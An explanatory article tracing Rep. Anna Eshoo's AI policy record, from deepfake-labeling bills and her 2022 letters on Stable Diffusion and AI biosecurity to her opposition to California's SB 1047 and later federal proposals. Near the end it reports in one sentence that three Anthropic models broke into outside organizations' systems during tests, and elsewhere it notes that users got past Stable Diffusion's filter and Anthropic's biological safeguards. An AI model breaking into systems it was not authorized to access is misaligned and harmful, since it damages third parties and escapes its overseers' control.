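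Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, objected that the bill would create more ways to sue AI companies. Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist, said companies might be wary of rules written by the agency. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology answered the general complaint about burdens by arguing that people would not accept the technology without more transparency. Removing the copyright findings may ease Levine's concern, but published details of training data could still help people sue.

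### Labels for AI-generated content

Eshoo introduced the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, H.R. 7766, on March 21, 2024, with Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican. Beyer and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, were the other original sponsors. All four sat on the House AI Task Force. The bill's findings mention a fake advertisement featuring Tom Hanks and robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice to discourage voting in New Hampshire.

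The bill had two parts. Under the first, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would set up task forces on ways to identify AI-generated content. They would work on watermarks, which are signals embedded in the content, and on metadata recording where a file came from.

The second part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2024) would require anyone offering a generative AI application to put a machine-readable disclosure in the images, audio and video it produced, and to take reasonable steps to stop people from removing the disclosure. Platforms with at least $50 million in annual revenue or 25 million monthly users would have to show users that information and leave it in place. The FTC would write and enforce the rules, but companies could comply by following industry guidelines the agency had approved.

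Adobe, which makes image-editing software and works on content labeling, supported the bill, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan House bill seeks labeling and disclosures for AI deepfakes*. The bill required platforms to label only content that already carried a disclosure, so someone who removed the disclosure, or used a tool that never added one, could still post an unlabeled fake. The developers' duties covered only pictures, sound and video, and for text the bill called only for standards.

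Foushee reintroduced the bill in April 2026 as H.R. 8479, with the duties on developers and platforms intact. In May she introduced another bill with the same name, H.R. 8893, which kept the NIST task forces but dropped every duty on companies. The Science Committee then made the task forces optional, although NIST would still have to support research on detecting and tracing AI content.

| | H.R. 7766 (March 2024) | H.R. 8479 (April 2026) | H.R. 8893, committee substitute (June 2026) |
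|---|---|---|---|
| NIST task forces | Required | Required | Optional |
| Developers must add disclosures | Yes | Yes | No |
| Large platforms must show and keep them | Yes | Yes | No |
| FTC enforcement | Yes | Yes | No |
| End date | None | None | December 31, 2032 |

Committee jurisdictions probably help explain the change. H.R. 7766 had gone first to Energy and Commerce, which handles consumer protection, and also to Science. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026) records that H.R. 8893 went to Science alone. Without the FTC provisions, Foushee needed the approval of only one committee, which approved the bill 35 to 0 on June 25. Lofgren offered an amendment for a pilot program to develop standards on user disclosure, but withdrew it.

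Foushee said the bill would "ensure Americans know when they are viewing or interacting with AI-generated content", according to the Office of Valerie Foushee's *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026). The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8893* (2026) does not require anyone to tell Americans when content is AI-generated. It could lead to better labels, but companies could choose whether to use them. Eshoo's requirement to use labels remains only in H.R. 8479.

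## The letters she signed

Eshoo explained her views on AI at greater length in her letters than in her bill announcements. In September 2022, as vice chair of the caucus, she asked the White House to act against the open release of an unsafe model, which lets anyone download, run and alter it. Two years later she asked California's governor to veto an AI safety bill, partly because she thought it would discourage open release.

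### Stable Diffusion

On August 22, 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. Vote Smart, which archives politicians' statements, dates Eshoo's letter about it to September 20. She wrote to Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, and Alondra Nelson, then acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

Eshoo began with the images people had already made with Stable Diffusion, according to the text Vote Smart reproduces. Chat room users had posted images of violently beaten Asian women, and users of the message board 4chan had posted pornography, some of it showing real people. OpenAI's competing model, DALL-E 2, blocked such requests. Stable Diffusion also had a filter, but anyone could use the open code to get around it.

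She held Stability AI responsible because it "knew or should have known" that people would misuse the model. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, had told users who wanted to make offensive images to do so on their own hardware after the release. Eshoo also cited reports that the company had released the model to help raise money. Since people ran the model privately, nobody could know how many illegal images they had made, but she thought it "both plausible and probable" that some were sexual images of children.

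Eshoo then compared AI models to nuclear information and materials, which can produce energy or "horrible atrocities". The government already used export controls to limit the release of technical data that has both good and dangerous uses. She asked Sullivan and Nelson to look into using the same powers on unsafe AI models, and to tell her office what other powers they might need.

The nuclear comparison supports the idea that a useful technology may need controls, but it is less helpful for deciding how to apply them. Governments can track uranium, but users can copy a model file without limit, and this one had been public for four weeks when she wrote. Because anyone abroad can download a file posted online, a ban on exporting a model would also, in practice, be a ban on publishing it openly.

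Eshoo praised Stability AI's aim of "democratizing access to AI" and argued that broader access to AI resources and testing could reduce the incentive to release unsafe models. She said she had led the effort to broaden access through "my leadership in the AI Caucus" and her legislation on what became the NAIRR. She did not explain how broader access would change the incentive. Presumably, researchers with a shared public service would depend less on what companies chose to publish. But such a service would not remove the motive she had attributed to Stability AI, which was to raise money.

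In *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2022), Ryan Khurana criticized her letter. He argued that every general-purpose tool has harmful uses, and that the law should punish offenders instead of restricting the tool in advance. Stability AI offered a filtered online version, and developers had built many new products on it in less than two months. Others had used the open code to rebuild many of DALL-E 2's features at much lower cost. Khurana thought restrictions would keep AI in the hands of large companies, and that open models could help people detect illegal images as well as make them.

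Khurana worked for a generative AI company, WOMBO.ai, so he had a commercial interest in the question. He also preferred punishing individual users, which does not address Eshoo's point that nobody could see what users made at home. His warning about large companies was more persuasive, and Eshoo made much the same argument in 2024.

### Biological threats

On October 18, 2022, Eshoo wrote to the same two White House offices about AI and biosecurity. DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP* reports that she again cited Stable Diffusion as an example of the harm that models can do without safeguards. She warned that people could easily use models meant for designing new drugs to design lethal molecules. She wanted the government to be as vigilant about these models as it was about "physical resources such as molecules or biologics". People were already misusing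 Stable Diffusion, but in this letter she asked officials to prevent a harm that had not yet happened.

Her staff announced the letter on October 25, two weeks before the midterm elections. Her office's archived *Press Releases* already describes her as "incoming Chair of the AI Caucus". She followed the letter with her 2023 biosecurity bill.

### The case against SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to cover AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and take reasonable steps to reduce the danger. They would also have had to disclose their safety plans, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

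Zoe Lofgren led the opposition from Congress. She wrote to Wiener on August 7, 2024, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Eshoo did not sign that letter, but on August 15 she and seven other California Democrats asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. The others were Lofgren, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They admitted it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on a state bill, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

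An Assembly committee approved the bill the same day, after Wiener accepted several amendments that Anthropic had suggested. He dropped a planned new agency and the threat of perjury charges, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, on August 19. They welcomed the changes but still asked the legislature to reject the bill.

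Their first objection was that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and that standards, benchmarks and evaluations were too underdeveloped to support such a restrictive law. Researchers still disagreed about the field's scope and definitions.

They also expected developers to keep their most capable models closed. They argued that openness had produced many of the key innovations in AI, made systems more transparent and safer, and let small firms compete. If only a few large companies had to comply, those companies might influence regulators to protect their own position. The eight members had told Newsom that it was "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*. Lofgren and Eshoo added that the bill would do little to stop misuse, because someone in another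 state could post a modified model for Californians to download.

In their view, SB 1047 dealt with speculative misuse while people were already using AI for scams and nonconsensual pornography. They preferred to prevent chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through federal rules on the physical tools needed to make them. They wrote that the country already had "robust controls" on many of the physical threats.

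Their last objection was that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. Both had defended California's privacy laws and its special status under the Clean Air Act against federal override. But they thought the state should defer on AI because Congress was working on its own rules, the federal government would have to negotiate international ones, and the United States needed to protect its lead over China.

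Lofgren and Eshoo supported some of the bill. They liked CalCompute, a planned public computing service for research with a similar purpose to the NAIRR, although they noted that its funding was unclear. They also backed the protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and a new requirement for public reporting.

Lofgren had made most of these arguments on August 7, some in almost the same words. She and Eshoo told Rivas that they had relied heavily on the Science Committee's Democratic staff, and listed one of Lofgren's committee aides as the contact. The 2022 letters, which Eshoo sent alone, are therefore better evidence of her reasoning.

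The two letters also differ in how Eshoo presented herself. In the Rivas letter, she cited her membership in the AI Task Force and the Energy and Commerce Committee and her past service on the Science Committee, but not her position as caucus co-chair. The most likely explanation is that the caucus had no formal role in AI policy and its Republican co-chair had no part in the letter.

### The replies and the veto

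Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group co-sponsoring SB 1047, answered the eight members by name. Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*, argued that society should not wait for perfect information before reducing a risk. The bill required only "reasonable care", and many leading developers had already promised the White House that they would do similar testing. Eshoo had welcomed those voluntary commitments in July 2023, so the argument that tests were immature was a better reason to keep a legal duty flexible than to have none.

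Gandhi also denied that the bill would force companies to follow NIST guidance that did not exist, saying the agency had released guidance in July. Wiener had been more careful in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), writing that NIST had issued a detailed draft but nothing final.

On open release, Gandhi pointed to an amendment that made anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result. The requirement to be able to shut a model down applied only while the developer controlled it. These changes partly met the members' objection, but the original developer could still be responsible after a cheaper modification. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that a developer could test a model properly and still be liable for what someone else did to it.

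Gandhi dismissed the idea that companies would leave the state, because the bill covered any large developer doing business in California. That reply does not address Lofgren and Eshoo's separate point about people elsewhere posting modified models. He made a stronger argument about Congress, writing that if the members wanted federal rules, they could pass a law that overrode California's.

He also accused the members of echoing industry talking points. An industry coalition did cite their letter in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), but this shows only that they had common ground, and Mozilla, a nonprofit, also opposed the bill.

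Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, reproduced by Vote Smart, he wanted rules based on evidence, as the members did. He also worried that a law covering only the largest models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. But he disagreed with the members about the role of states. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress did not act.

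Newsom did not mention the members' letters or open release. OpenAI, Meta and prominent researchers had also opposed the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024), so it is hard to tell how much the letters mattered. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that the federal government should handle the issue.

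Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, then asked the members who had sought the veto to lead on national policy, when Eshoo had about three months left in office. MacKenzie writes in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that the group wanted them to start with the whistleblower protections they had endorsed, because restrictive secrecy agreements had stopped AI company staff from telling federal officials about risks.

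### Did she change her mind about open release?

The contrast between 2022 and 2024 comes partly from differences between the cases. Eshoo objected to Stable Diffusion after people had begun misusing it. The harms she described, mainly violent and pornographic images, were the kind she and Lofgren later said SB 1047 neglected. She also stressed present harms in October 2023, when she signed a letter about Britain's AI summit (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2023). The signers wanted attention to how algorithms affect people's access to housing, credit and jobs.

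She was also consistent in preferring federal action, since she had sent her 2022 appeal to the White House. The government had meanwhile studied open models more closely, and in July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting them yet and recommended monitoring them instead. Lofgren cited this advice to Wiener.

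Eshoo's views on what a developer owed the public are harder to reconcile. In 2022 she blamed Stability AI for misuse that it should have foreseen. In 2024 she and her colleagues objected to SB 1047 because developers could not completely control their users, but the bill required only reasonable care, which is close to the standard she had applied to Stability AI. Blocking a model's publication with export controls would also have been stricter than requiring its developer to test it first.

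Her approach to biological weapons changed less. In October 2022 she wanted the government to watch AI models as closely as physical materials, while in 2024 she wanted it to concentrate on the physical tools. She had worked on both. She and Senator Ed Markey proposed the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which dealt with made-to-order DNA. Markey mentions the act in *Brownley Leads Bipartisan Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*, from the Office of Rep. Julia Brownley.

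Lofgren and Eshoo did not tell Rivas about the 2022 letters. Eshoo probably changed her mind about how responsible a developer should be for misuse of an open model, while continuing to favor federal rules and public access to computing.

### How the arguments have fared

Evidence since 2024 supports Eshoo's interest in physical controls but not the claim that these controls were already robust. Companies that make DNA to order had screened customers voluntarily since 2009, but not all did. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes screening as uneven and likely to miss AI-generated agents over time. In 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined a call for mandatory screening, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI, Anthropic & Microsoft CEOs Call for Stricter Laws Against AI Biothreats*.

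On November 5, 2026, the White House told recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. Pannu (2025) had recommended to Congress that a federal AI center also identify the few biological models that pose a risk to society, so it could assess them. Eshoo has stayed involved in the subject by joining the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) in September 2025.

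The risks that Lofgren and Eshoo called speculative have become more concrete, though these accounts record no AI-assisted attack of the kind SB 1047 was meant to prevent. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that users had got around its biological safeguards. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not allege that they meant harm. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models broke into the systems of three outside organizations during tests, according to CFO Dive.

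In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also includes whistleblower protections and plans for CalCompute, so California enacted the main parts of SB 1047 that Lofgren and Eshoo had supported. In his *SB 53 Signing Message*, Newsom pointed to the lack of a comprehensive federal framework.

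In June 2025, after Eshoo had left Congress, California's House Democrats used a similar argument against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, objecting to stopping the states "without any meaningful federal alternative" (California House Democrats, 2025). Opposing a ban on all state AI laws is compatible with opposing one state bill, but Wiener had also cited the lack of a federal alternative as his reason for SB 1047.

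By November 16, 2026, Congress had still not passed a law giving the government broad powers over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. Members have written several proposals:

- Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, drafted rules on transparency, outside audits and whistleblower protection for developers of the most powerful models. The draft would override state laws on model development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.
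- The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members and others introduced in July, would let the Commerce Department suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".
- Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft also bears on the question Eshoo raised in 2022. It lists releasing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run and alter it, among the changes that can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Developers could still release models openly, but they would have to consider the danger first.
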